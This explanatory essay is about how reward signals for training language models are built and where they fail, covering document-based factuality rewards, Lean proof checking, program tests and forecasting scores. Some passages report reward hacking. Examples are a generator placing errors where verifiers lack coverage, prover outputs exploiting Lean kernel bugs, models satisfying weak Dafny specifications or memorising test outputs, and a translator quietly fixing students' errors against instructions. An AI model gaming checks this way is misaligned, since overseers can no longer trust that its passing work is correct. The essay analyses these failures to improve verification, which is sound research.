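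In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) later found much smaller gains from both rewards when they trained five models with each and tested them on five benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B, the share of supported claims rose from 60.2% to 60.3% with VeriScore and to 62.7% with Binary RAR. On biographies, Binary RAR lowered the share from 30.7% to 29.6%, although Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported a larger improvement there than on their other test of long answers. Llama-3.1-8B's score for giving enough correct claims rose from 67.7 to about 81 with either reward, but its share of supported claims hardly changed.

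Luo and colleagues used both rewards as baselines for their own method, and baselines often get less tuning, so their result doesn't show that Binary RAR fails. But the size of its benefit clearly depends a lot on the set-up.

### "Not contradicted" and "supported"

A stricter reward could close the gap shown by the invented baker. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 only if every sentence in an answer had support. For Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%. But the model's score for covering the points a good answer needs fell from 0.46 to 0.33, and its win rate in creative writing fell from 21% to 11%. The number of claims per answer fell by more than half for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

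They then gave 50% of the reward for full support, 40% for covering a list of required points and 10% for relevance. Coverage rose to 0.50 and the creative-writing win rate to 29%, but only 27% of answers were fully supported, which erased most of the gain in support. Other language models had drafted the lists of required points, so this part of the reward depended on which points those models listed as important.

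Asking for supporting evidence also makes the verifier's job harder. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains models to label claims "support", "refute" or "not enough info". A model can take a shortcut by labelling a claim as supported after checking only one part of it. To discourage this, the training gives the full reward for a correct label only if the model has found all the right evidence, and half the reward if it has found more than half.

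### What a verifier misses

Binary RAR can't detect an error about a subject that no saved passage covers. Suppose the passages cover 60% of a generator's false claims and the verifier detects 80% of the resulting contradictions. Binary RAR then catches 48% of the false claims, so an answer with one false claim passes 52% of the time. It misses false claims about obscure subjects much more often than those about well-documented ones, so a generator could learn to make its errors on subjects the pages don't cover. The team's search method adds to this risk, because a search based on one existing answer mostly finds pages about the topics in that answer.

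Some evidence suggests this didn't happen on a large scale. The final tests by Chen, Asai and colleagues required support for each claim, so an invented detail that no document covered would count as wrong. On biographies, such wrong claims fell from about 21 per answer to 5.

Missing pages have the opposite effect on VeriScore, making true claims look unsupported. If wrongful rejections mostly delay learning, as they did for Egashira and colleagues, this should be the less dangerous error. But the rejections aren't random here either, since VeriScore wrongly rejects specialised facts more often than commonplace ones.

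The verifier can misread a page even when it is the right one. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, tested models on ten datasets of human judgments about whether a document supports a claim. GPT-4 reached a balanced accuracy of 75.3%, and the team's own much smaller evaluator, FENCE, reached 74.7%. Balanced accuracy averages the acceptance rate for supported claims and the rejection rate for unsupported ones, so 75% corresponds to a Youden's index of 0.5. If the errors were random, an index of 0.5 would be enough for training to improve the generator. These models are old, and current ones are probably better.

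The verifier and generator in Binary RAR were both Qwen models, and related models tend to share mistakes. A retrieved passage should reduce this problem, because the verifier can read a date there instead of recalling it. The final tests also used GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it as judges, so the measured gains don't depend on a weakness specific to Qwen.

### When the documents are wrong

Documents record what people have written, which isn't always true. If most pages repeat an error, an answer with that error earns the full reward, and a correct answer earns nothing. Retrieval is least useful in such cases, because the generator probably learned the same error from the same pages. It helps most with facts that are well documented but too rare for the generator to have memorised.

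The two rewards also treat conflicting pages differently. In Chen, Asai and colleagues' claim-by-claim version, the verifier must consider whether each source is trustworthy, and it marks a claim as inconclusive if one page supports it and another contradicts it. The instructions for Binary RAR don't cover conflicts or source quality, so a true answer could lose its entire reward because a single page has a wrong date.

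Ordinary search results can be unreliable evidence. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected the top ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions and had GPT-5-mini compare them with reference answers. It rated only 51.7% of the pages correct. The others weren't necessarily false, since a page can be relevant to a question without answering it, but a verifier that accepts any page it receives takes a considerable risk.

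The team then simulated a web filling up with machine-written pages. They had a small model combine the original pages into new articles optimised for search engines, and added these until they made up 67% of the pool. The new articles filled about 80% of the top ten results, whether BM25 or a language model did the ranking. Accuracy hardly changed for answers based on these results. It went from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model.

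The new articles repeat information from the same ten original pages, so they add no independent evidence even though accuracy stays stable. Eight matching passages in a search result might also come from one source, and neither reward checks for this.

In another test, the added pages contained deliberately altered facts. The language-model ranker kept almost all of these pages out of the top ten, but BM25 gave them 19% to 24% of the top-ten places once they made up at least half of the pool. The model that wrote the answers rarely cited them, and accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. Binary RAR also ranks passages with BM25, but it searches only pages that Google has already selected.

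Sometimes the generator itself wrote the retrieved documents. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had models answer questions from web pages, turned some of the answers into articles, and added those articles to the pages for the next round. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. When they asked GPT-5.2 for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, its ten answers at first named different people. After five rounds, each streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. Even one self-written article could start this convergence, because the models cited their own articles more often than other pages of similar quality.

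Druck and Smith, who work at the marketing firm Graphite, chose questions without a single correct answer, so their experiment measures a loss of variety, not accuracy. Still, an article that the generator wrote is not outside evidence, even if a search engine returns it. Binary RAR avoids this problem within a training run because the team saved the pages beforehand, but a later model might train on pages that an earlier one wrote.

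### Filtering by what the model knows

An experiment in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman, Ravichander and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the case for documents. Models often became more accurate when researchers used the models' own internal knowledge, rather than a set of documents, to decide what went into the training data.

They worked with three models of about 7 billion parameters and three kinds of text: biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. Each model wrote ten texts per subject, and another model split the texts into claims, which they filtered in two ways. One filter kept the claims that the subject's Wikipedia text supported. The other used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity, as it processes a claim, whether the claim is true. They then joined the remaining claims into new texts, with the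 same number of claims for each filter, and fine-tuned the model on those texts.

| Mistral-7B after fine-tuning on | Supported claims, biographies | Supported claims, plots |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 34.4% |
| Its own claims, chosen at random | 53.4% | 52.1% |
| Its own claims, filtered by documents | 69.5% | 67.5% |
| Its own claims, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 70.9% |

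The probe did at least as well as the documents for all three models and all three kinds of text, by margins of 0.1 to 7.9 percentage points, even though more of the claims in the document-filtered data were correct. But Mistral's biographies shrank from about 63 claims to between 10 and 13, and the model declined to write more than a quarter of the biographies. Much of the gain came from saying less, since even the random filter produced a large improvement.

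The probe still depended on documents. Newman and colleagues trained it on claims about other subjects (250 people, for the biographies), using labels from the document filter, and then applied it to new subjects. They also used documents to score the final results, so documents defined what counted as true in both training and evaluation.

Newman and colleagues suggest that training on true but unfamiliar claims encourages a model to make claims about things it doesn't know, which could explain why a probe would do better than the documents themselves. Suppose a model doesn't know the birth year of an obscure chemist and picks one of ten plausible years at random. Over ten samples, it has a 65% chance of getting the year right at least once. The document filter keeps only the correct guesses, but fine-tuning on them teaches the model to state birth years for obscure chemists, and for a new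 chemist it will be wrong nine times out of ten. A good probe would detect that the model is unsure and reject all ten guesses, so the model would learn to leave the year out.

Two results fit this explanation. The probe's advantage was generally greatest for rarer subjects, and the claims that only the document filter accepted tended to be longer and more detailed.

Training with a reward based on the same documents discourages guessing, because failed guesses count too. If the saved pages give the chemist's birth year, a guess is rewarded one time in ten, while leaving the year out is rewarded every time. Fine-tuning on filtered text doesn't discourage guessing, because the nine failed guesses never enter the training data.

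Chen, Asai and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on whichever of its eight answers had the highest VeriScore, the share of incorrect claims in long answers fell only from 61.9% to 60.9%. When they used VeriScore as a reward for reinforcement learning, the share fell to 40.6%. Reinforcement learning also keeps sampling new answers as the model changes, so the treatment of failed guesses may not explain the whole difference.

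Both findings can hold, because documents are better for deciding whether a claim is true, while a model's internal state can help decide whether it should make that kind of claim at all. Xie and colleagues use both. When FENCE finds a false claim, they ask the generator, without any documents, whether the claim is factual. If the generator answers "unknown", they delete the claim; otherwise they correct it. Training on the revised answers raised Llama3-8B's share of factual claims from 51.0% to 65.4%, and the model wrote less about unfamiliar subjects and more about popular ones.

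Luo and colleagues' method uses search results to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. It then trains the model to produce these labels itself and to base its answer on the reliable steps. The method raised Qwen3-8B's share of supported claims from 60.2% to 70.8%, but the model's score for giving enough correct claims fell from 79.4 to 73.1.

A probe alone would have trouble detecting a misconception that the model has learned thoroughly, since the internal activity might look the same as for a fact it has learned. It would also miss a fact that has changed since the model's training. An up-to-date page can expose both kinds of error if its author didn't make the same mistake.

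## What do proof checkers and program tests settle?

A retrieved page is only as reliable as its author. A mathematical proof requires less trust in its author because other people can check every step, and a program can too if the proof is written in a formal language. These proof checkers are the strictest discriminators available for training. But they can check only formal statements, so a person or a model must first translate the question into one, and the translation can be wrong.

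### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. It represents a statement as a type, which in programming means a kind of value, such as "whole number" or "list". A proof of the statement is a value of that type. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The proof is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean checks the proof by confirming that the function returns a value of the right type, much as a compiler does for ordinary programs.

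Longer proofs would be tedious to write this way, so users build them with tactics, small programs that break the current goal into simpler ones. A tactic can be as complicated as its author likes, because it only produces a piece of the proof, and a small program in Lean called the kernel checks the finished proof. If a bug in a tactic leads to an invalid proof, the kernel should reject it.

Every proof also rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Three axioms are standard, but users can declare others, including the theorem they are supposed to prove. They can also write "sorry", a placeholder that lets Lean provisionally accept an unfinished proof. A careful check therefore lists every axiom behind a proof and rejects the proof if any is unexpected.

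### From verdict to reward

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues describe, learns from Lean's checks of its proofs. Its core network has 3 billion parameters and was trained first on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Given the current goal, the network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take.

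The system needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about 1 million ordinary maths problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each. For each attempt, the system picks a statement and decides at random whether to try to prove or disprove it. A search program then tries the network's suggestions in Lean, discards invalid ones and concentrates on the most promising.

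Each tactic subtracts one point from a proof's score, so shorter proofs score higher. When a goal splits into parts, only the longest branch counts, so branches of three and five tactics subtract five points rather than eight. This encourages the system to divide problems evenly. The network then trains only on the successful proofs and disproofs, learning to predict their tactics and the number of steps remaining. A separate run of Lean confirms that each success uses only the three standard axioms.

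This filtering works even if the generator is usually wrong, because the verifier almost never accepts a false statement. The remaining errors are omissions, where a true statement gets no reward because the search ran out of time. These errors mostly delay learning.

AlphaProof can also learn from bad translations of problems into formal statements. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the translating model got 60% right overall but only 33% in combinatorics. A mistranslation only changes which statement the network practises on, and if AlphaProof proves or disproves that statement, the label is correct for it.

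Experts translated the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into formal language by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Some problems required finding an answer, such as all functions with a certain property, as well as proving it. For these, a language model proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. Together with a second system for geometry, AlphaProof scored at the level of a silver medal.

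Newer systems do much better, even without special training. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, used an off-the-shelf model to prove all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad and 669 of 672 from an undergraduate competition.

### The Riemann hypothesis

When Lean accepts a proof, three questions remain separate: whether the proof is valid, whether it proves the statement it was supposed to prove, and whether that statement means what people intended.

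All three came up in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read in a day, but a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using four criteria.

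The statement had to be right. Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, already contained a definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, and says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

Mathematicians already knew that the negative even numbers are zeros of the zeta function. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input.

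The code had to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.

The code also had to prove that exact statement, not a different one with the same name. The community wrote a separate file containing the statement and importing only Mathlib, and two independent tools compared that statement with the theorem in Alpöge's code. A changed copy of Mathlib could still have altered the meaning of the terms in the statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out by confirming that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte.

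Finally, the proof had to be valid. Sutherland found that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did several independent checkers written in different programming languages. These checkers read an exported data file, so nothing in the original source code could interfere with them. The nanoda checker took 28 minutes, and con-leche took a little over three.

| Question | What settled it | What could have gone wrong |
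|---|---|---|
| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers and a list of axioms | A faulty checker or an added axiom |
| Does it prove the given statement? | Two comparison tools | A different theorem with the same name |
| Does the statement mean the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts who read the definition | A mistranslation |

Programs were enough to answer the questions in the first two rows, but people had to answer the last one. That was unusually easy here because the hypothesis is short and famous, and its formal version existed before the proof. People could not check 80 million machine-translated statements as carefully.

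### Bugs in the checkers

The community had good reason to use several checkers. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in the kernel that could have made it accept a proof of a false statement. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it didn't affect the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs. The other, fixed six days later, could affect that procedure. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that nanoda didn't share this bug. But nanoda had an unrelated bug, since fixed, and a single proof could have exploited both.

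Independent checkers protect well against accidental errors. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. The protection is weaker against a generator that trains on their verdicts. Such a generator is rewarded only when both checkers accept a proof, so if they ever both accept an invalid one, training will make similar proofs more likely.

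In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to. But Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, report that at least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on an older bug, which made Lean report success for proofs that the kernel had not properly checked. Both observations can be true because a model can find a loophole without looking for one, as the generators did in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. The reward will then reinforce its use.

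Breitner, who created con-leche, argues that the real remedy is a verified checker, one proved never to accept a false theorem. Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, have such proofs. These assume only standard set theory, so they also address the worry that Lean's logic itself might be flawed. Users still have to trust set theory and the compiler and hardware that run the checker, but they could hardly ask for more assurance that a proof is valid.

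### Statements that mean something else

None of these checks helps if the formal statement is a mistranslation. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) illustrates this with the calculus theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact exactly when it is closed and bounded.) The paper gives three translations, and Lean accepts all of them as well-formed.

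| Translation | Formal claim about a continuous function $f$ on a compact set $K$ | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If $K$ isn't empty, some $x$ in $K$ has $f(y)\le f(x)$ for every $y$ in $K$ | True |
| Condition dropped | Some $x$ in $K$ has $f(y)\le f(x)$ for every $y$ in $K$ | False if $K$ is empty |
| Order swapped | For every $y$ in $K$, some $x$ in $K$ has $f(y)\le f(x)$ | Trivially true, with $x=y$ |

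The English sentence omits the condition that the set has at least one point, because mathematicians take that for granted. The translation that also omits it is therefore the most literal one, but it is false. A faithful translation must match what the author meant, including any conditions left unstated.

For a system like AlphaProof, all three are usable exercises. They become a problem when a developer uses Lean to judge answers in ordinary language. The version without the condition would lead the discriminator to reject a true theorem. Swapping the order is worse, because it would also make false claims provable. For example, it's false that every continuous function on a *bounded* set attains its maximum, but a translation that swaps the order is again trivially true. Trying to disprove each statement would expose the dropped condition but not the swapped order.

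In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of one model's translations in graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. They also tested ways to detect such changes. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, checking whether Lean could prove the statement caught 41% of the altered translations, a language model acting as judge caught 63%, and their own method caught 90%. Their method tests what follows from the formal statement. For example, if a translation wrongly covers all intervals instead of only closed ones, the method might try the function $1/x$ between 0 and 1. These figures are rough and come from a workshop paper whose counts of test cases don't quite add up.

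Published benchmarks have similar faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 came with mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or a set of assumptions that nothing could satisfy. Most of the others were warnings about possible faults, and many versions share the same problems, so the total isn't an error rate.

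Many of the warnings concern Lean's arithmetic. Functions in Lean must always return a value, so it defines 2/0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as 0. The harmless-looking claim that $(a-b)+b=a$ then fails for natural numbers $a=2$ and $b=3$, because the left side is 3.

In other cases the original problem was wrong. One benchmark gives the whole-number solutions of $x^2+y^2-1=4xy$ as $x+u\sqrt3=(2+\sqrt3)^n$, where $u=y-2x$. The left side should be $u+x\sqrt3$. For example, the solution $x=1$, $y=4$ has $u=2$, so the corrected left side is $2+\sqrt3$, which matches the right side when $n=1$. A false statement like this lowers every prover's score because it has no valid proof. Contradictory assumptions raise scores because they make any conclusion provable.

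### Translations that repair mistakes

Translation errors are especially common in incorrect proof steps, where they do a discriminator the most harm. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari et al., 2026) describes a tool for a university linear algebra course. Students write proofs in ordinary language, language models translate each step into Lean, and the tool reports which steps Lean can verify. Experts reviewed the translations of 137 proofs and judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%).

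In 12 cases, the tool had silently repaired the student's mistake. For instance, a student might leave out a transpose and so multiply two matrices whose dimensions don't match. Lean can't compile such a statement, so the translating model kept revising its version until Lean accepted it, even though it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning. The requirement to compile, which developers often use as a quality filter, caused these translation errors.

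Overall, 3.5% of the translations were unfaithful, but translations of wrong steps, which a discriminator has to catch, were about ten times as likely to be unfaithful. If a developer trained a generator with such a pipeline, the generator could earn rewards for flawed proofs that the translator had corrected.

### Protecting the statement

The simplest safeguard is to stop the prover from changing the statement. Ganguly and colleagues freeze the file through the theorem statement, so the prover can edit only the proof. Another program compares the result with the original and rejects unfinished proofs and unapproved axioms. A separate agent writes each statement before the prover starts, so the prover cannot choose an easier one.

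They used this arrangement to create tasks from programming problems. One agent writes a solution in Rust, and software translates it into Lean. The statement writer then produces claims about the program, some meant to be true and others false, for example because they are off by one. The prover tries to prove each claim or its negation. If it disproves a claim that was supposed to be true, either the program or the claim has a mistake. In a sample of 2,000 statements, the prover proved 1,054 within half an hour each.

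Ganguly and colleagues suggest using the outcomes to reward both the prover and the statement writer, but they haven't tested this. The writer would be rewarded when a claim turned out true or false as intended, which would favor obvious claims, such as that a list has at least zero entries. A filter removes trivial statements beforehand, but training would push the writer toward ones that the filter misses.

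Freezing a statement stops the prover from changing it but doesn't correct an existing mistranslation. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, look for mistranslations by having a model translate a text into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. They tested this on 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules and tried to diagnose and repair the failures. The rules that still failed changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed, according to a separate language model that compared the English texts.

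Amrollahi and colleagues warn that the two logical versions can agree and both be wrong. With the calculus theorem, for example, a literal translator drops the condition that the set isn't empty. The translation back into English reproduces the original sentence, and the next translation drops the condition again, so the solver correctly reports that the two versions are equivalent. When one model does all the translating, a round trip has the same weakness as a majority vote, because it measures only whether the model is consistent.

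A discriminator can also give formal evidence less weight when the translation looks doubtful. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a Lean result only if a language model rates the translated statement as faithful. The system correctly located the first error in an Olympiad proof, or recognised that there was none, in 81.4% of cases, compared with 72.3% for a model that judged the proof directly. The rating still comes from a model, which can overlook the same things as the translator.

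People can provide a more independent check, even if they don't know Lean. LeanSide translates each formal step back into ordinary language and displays it beside the student's own version. Students recognised 83% of the translations that the experts considered unfaithful. They knew what they had meant, which can't be recovered from the formal statement. This check is too slow for every training example, but people could check a sample to estimate how often the translator fails.

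### Program tests

Most software has no formal specification, so developers usually rely on tests. A test suite lists some inputs and the output each should produce. It is also a specification, but it covers only those inputs, whereas a proof covers every input allowed by the statement being proved.

If a program fails on a share $q$ of inputs, $n$ randomly chosen tests all miss the fault with probability $(1-q)^n$. Suppose a calendar program is wrong only on 29 February, which is one day in 1,461. A hundred random dates will miss the mistake 93% of the time. An experienced tester would include that date deliberately, so well-chosen tests can do much better than random ones, but only for faults the tester anticipates.

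The gap can be large. In 2023, Liu and colleagues gave a popular set of Python exercises about 80 times as many tests, and language models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. The drop shows how many wrong programs a widely used test suite could miss, but it is weak evidence about today's error rates, because those models are old and the original exercises had few tests.

Training makes the gap more serious, because a generator can learn what the tests don't check. It might memorise expected outputs or handle only the kinds of input that appear in the tests. Systematic false acceptances like these do more damage than random ones.

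A formal specification can also have gaps. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof checker will correctly accept the proof. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and rewarded programs that met their specifications. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the rise came from programs that satisfied weak specifications without solving the intended problem.

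Tan then removed vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their programs in response to the verifier's messages. On the cleaner tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks and the training method had both changed, so the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the earlier success was false. But the improvement on the cleaner tasks suggests that models can learn real skill from the verifier's rewards when the specifications are sound.

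### Letting the computer supply the answer

Some training methods avoid the specification problem by using questions about what programs do. In Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, one model both invents programming tasks and solves them. It writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. The model may then have to predict the output, or find an input that produces it. The interpreter's result is outside evidence even though the model wrote the question, and nothing can be mistranslated, because the question is only about what the program does. In a third kind of task, the model has to reconstruct a program from examples. The specification problem returns here, because a wrong program can match every example.

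LADDER, also from 2025, applies a similar idea to integrals. The model practises on simpler variants that it generates from a hard integral, and a program checks its answers numerically. To check whether $F$ is an antiderivative of $f$, the program can compare $F(b)-F(a)$ with a numerical estimate of the area under $f$ between $a$ and $b$.

The choice of interval matters. For $f(x)=2x$, the correct answer is $x^2$, but the wrong answer $x^4$ also passes between −1 and 1, because both formulas change by zero over that interval. Between 0 and 2, they change by 4 and 16, so $x^4$ fails. A few randomly chosen intervals will expose almost any wrong formula, so this is a much better test than running an ordinary program on a few cases.

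### Adding a check to a majority vote

Tool checks can help even when they are fairly unreliable. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, added a tool check to majority-vote training on maths problems. For each sampled solution, a small language model turns the calculations into a Python program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, the solution gets extra votes, typically five instead of one.

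On the three models examined, the check was right about three quarters of the time. Only 25% to 39% of the solutions that passed were correct, mainly because most solutions to these hard problems were wrong. The reported figures imply that the check passed roughly half of the correct solutions and a fifth of the wrong ones.

Even so, that can be enough to change the result of a vote. Suppose that 20 of 64 samples share a wrong answer, 14 have the right one, and the rest are scattered among other answers. An ordinary vote picks the wrong answer. If the check passes 4 of the 20 and 7 of the 14, and each sample that passes counts as five votes instead of one, the wrong answer gets 16 + 20 = 36 votes and the right one gets 7 + 35 = 42. Counting only the solutions that passed worked less well in the experiments, probably because it left too few votes to average out the check's mistakes.

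A maths model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 15.8% on a 2024 American contest after ordinary majority-vote training and 20.8% with the check, a gain of only about one and a half problems out of 30. The check also improved the score in all 14 other comparisons of models and tests, though often by only one to three points. The models trained on the test questions, without the answers, but the check still helped when the maths model trained on one test and took another.

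Running the code contributed part of the improvement. The maths model scored 18.3% when a language model checked its solutions without running any code. It scored only 16.7% when it wrote the checking programs itself, although two other models did almost as well with their own checks as with those of a separate coding model. Giving the generator direct access to the tools and taking a majority vote over the results did worse than ordinary voting. Liao and colleagues attribute this to failed tool calls, which add errors unrelated to the reasoning.

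The check was most useful on logic puzzles, where a solver could test the answer more completely. In one puzzle, A and B each either always lie or always tell the truth. A says that B is a liar, and B says that A and B are of different kinds. If A were truthful, B would be a liar, but then B's statement would be true. So A is the liar and B is truthful. A language model translated such puzzles into logical formulas, and the solver tested whether the proposed answer satisfied them. Accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after majority-vote training and 78.5% after training with the solver.

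The maths problems are harder to check this way because the program is based on the solution it tests. The program can catch an arithmetic error, but if the solution rests on a misreading of the problem, the program may repeat the misreading and produce the same wrong number.

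## How can events and measurements in the world serve as labels?

An election result can serve as a label for a model's forecast because voters decide it independently of the model. If a model forecasts the winner today, anyone can later check the forecast against the result, regardless of how many of the model's samples agreed. Court rulings, inflation figures and thermometer readings can serve as labels in the same way. Forecasters call the later decision on how a question came out its "resolution".

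An outcome adds information that neither the model nor anyone else had at the time of the forecast. But a sensible forecast is a probability, and a single outcome can't show that it was right. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain, for example, may be followed by a wet day or a dry one. The reward therefore has to favour the right probability on average over many events.

### Why honest forecasts score best

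The usual reward comes from the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Let $p$ be the forecast probability, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is $(p-y)^2$. If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The term $q(1-q)$ doesn't depend on the forecast, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when the forecast $p$ equals the true probability $q$. For an event with a probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 therefore has the lowest expected penalty.

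| Forecast | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty | Penalty if a majority vote for "yes" is the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The last column replaces the outcome with the model's own consensus. If most samples lean towards "yes", the label is "yes" every time, so the best forecast is 1.0. Rewarding agreement therefore pushes forecasts towards certainty even when the event's probability is close to 50%.

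Real outcomes have the same effect if the reward only counts correct guesses. For events that happen 70% of the time, always answering "yes" is right 70% of the time, while answering "yes" in a random 70% of cases is right only 58% of the time. A forecaster needs both the outcome and a proper scoring rule, which is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief.

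The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A 99% forecast of something that doesn't happen is penalized 4.6 under the logarithmic score and 0.98 under the Brier score. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic reports that training was steadier with the Brier score, possibly because its penalties are limited.

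The choice among proper rules seems to matter only moderately. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions with each of five rules. All five improved the Brier score on new questions, from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173. A rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50% improved it least. The other four scored between 0.165 and 0.168, too close to rank with only one run per rule in the main comparison.

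### How rescaling can undo the scoring rule

The common training method divides by the group's standard deviation, which is a mistake for forecasts. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in large groups this division changes the probability that training aims for. The target for each outcome becomes proportional to $q_k/\sigma_k$, where $q_k$ is the outcome's true probability and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the forecasts' scores if that outcome occurs.

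Suppose the forecasts for a yes-or-no event cluster around $p$. With either the Brier or the logarithmic score, the formula then gives a target $\tilde q$ with odds of roughly

$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the true probability is 0.7 and the forecasts are already at 0.7, the target is 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target rises to 0.93, and then to 0.97. The odds multiply in the same way as under majority voting, even though the outcomes are real and the score is proper.

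Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had already found this in a simulation with 20 kinds of event. With the division, forecasts went to the lowest value allowed when the true rate was below 50% and to the highest when it was above. Without the division, forecasts matched the true rates almost exactly. Ye and colleagues found the same tendency in a large language model. The division made the model's probabilities worse but hardly changed how often its top choice was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

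### From a news story to a reward

Forecasting websites such as Metaculus have too few questions for large-scale training, so developers get language models to write more. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) started with about 248,000 news articles. For each article, one model drafted three short-answer questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. Another model discarded questions that the article didn't clearly answer, kept the best one from each article and rewrote any wording that gave the answer away. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer before this rewriting. The final set had 52,183 questions, from roughly 745,000 drafts.

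The next step is to hide everything that became public after the forecast date from the generator. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives the generator, which it calls the predictor, only news from before a cutoff date. A separate model called the resolver, which doesn't change during training, uses later news to determine whether the event happened, without access to the forecasts.

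The predictor then writes several chains of reasoning for the same question, each ending in a probability. A single outcome can score them all, because the event doesn't depend on the forecasts. Training makes the predictor more likely to produce the reasoning that led to the better-scoring forecasts.

Most projects replay past events, so they already have the outcomes and can train immediately. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that waits for outcomes instead. Every evening at eight, it gives a model 500 questions that should resolve the next day. The model searches the web and makes its forecasts, and the system stores its searches and reasoning. At 8:30 the next evening, after sending out the new questions, the system collects the available outcomes, calculates the Brier rewards and updates the model. This is much slower than replay, but the answers can't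 leak because they don't exist yet when the model makes its forecasts.

### What the training achieved

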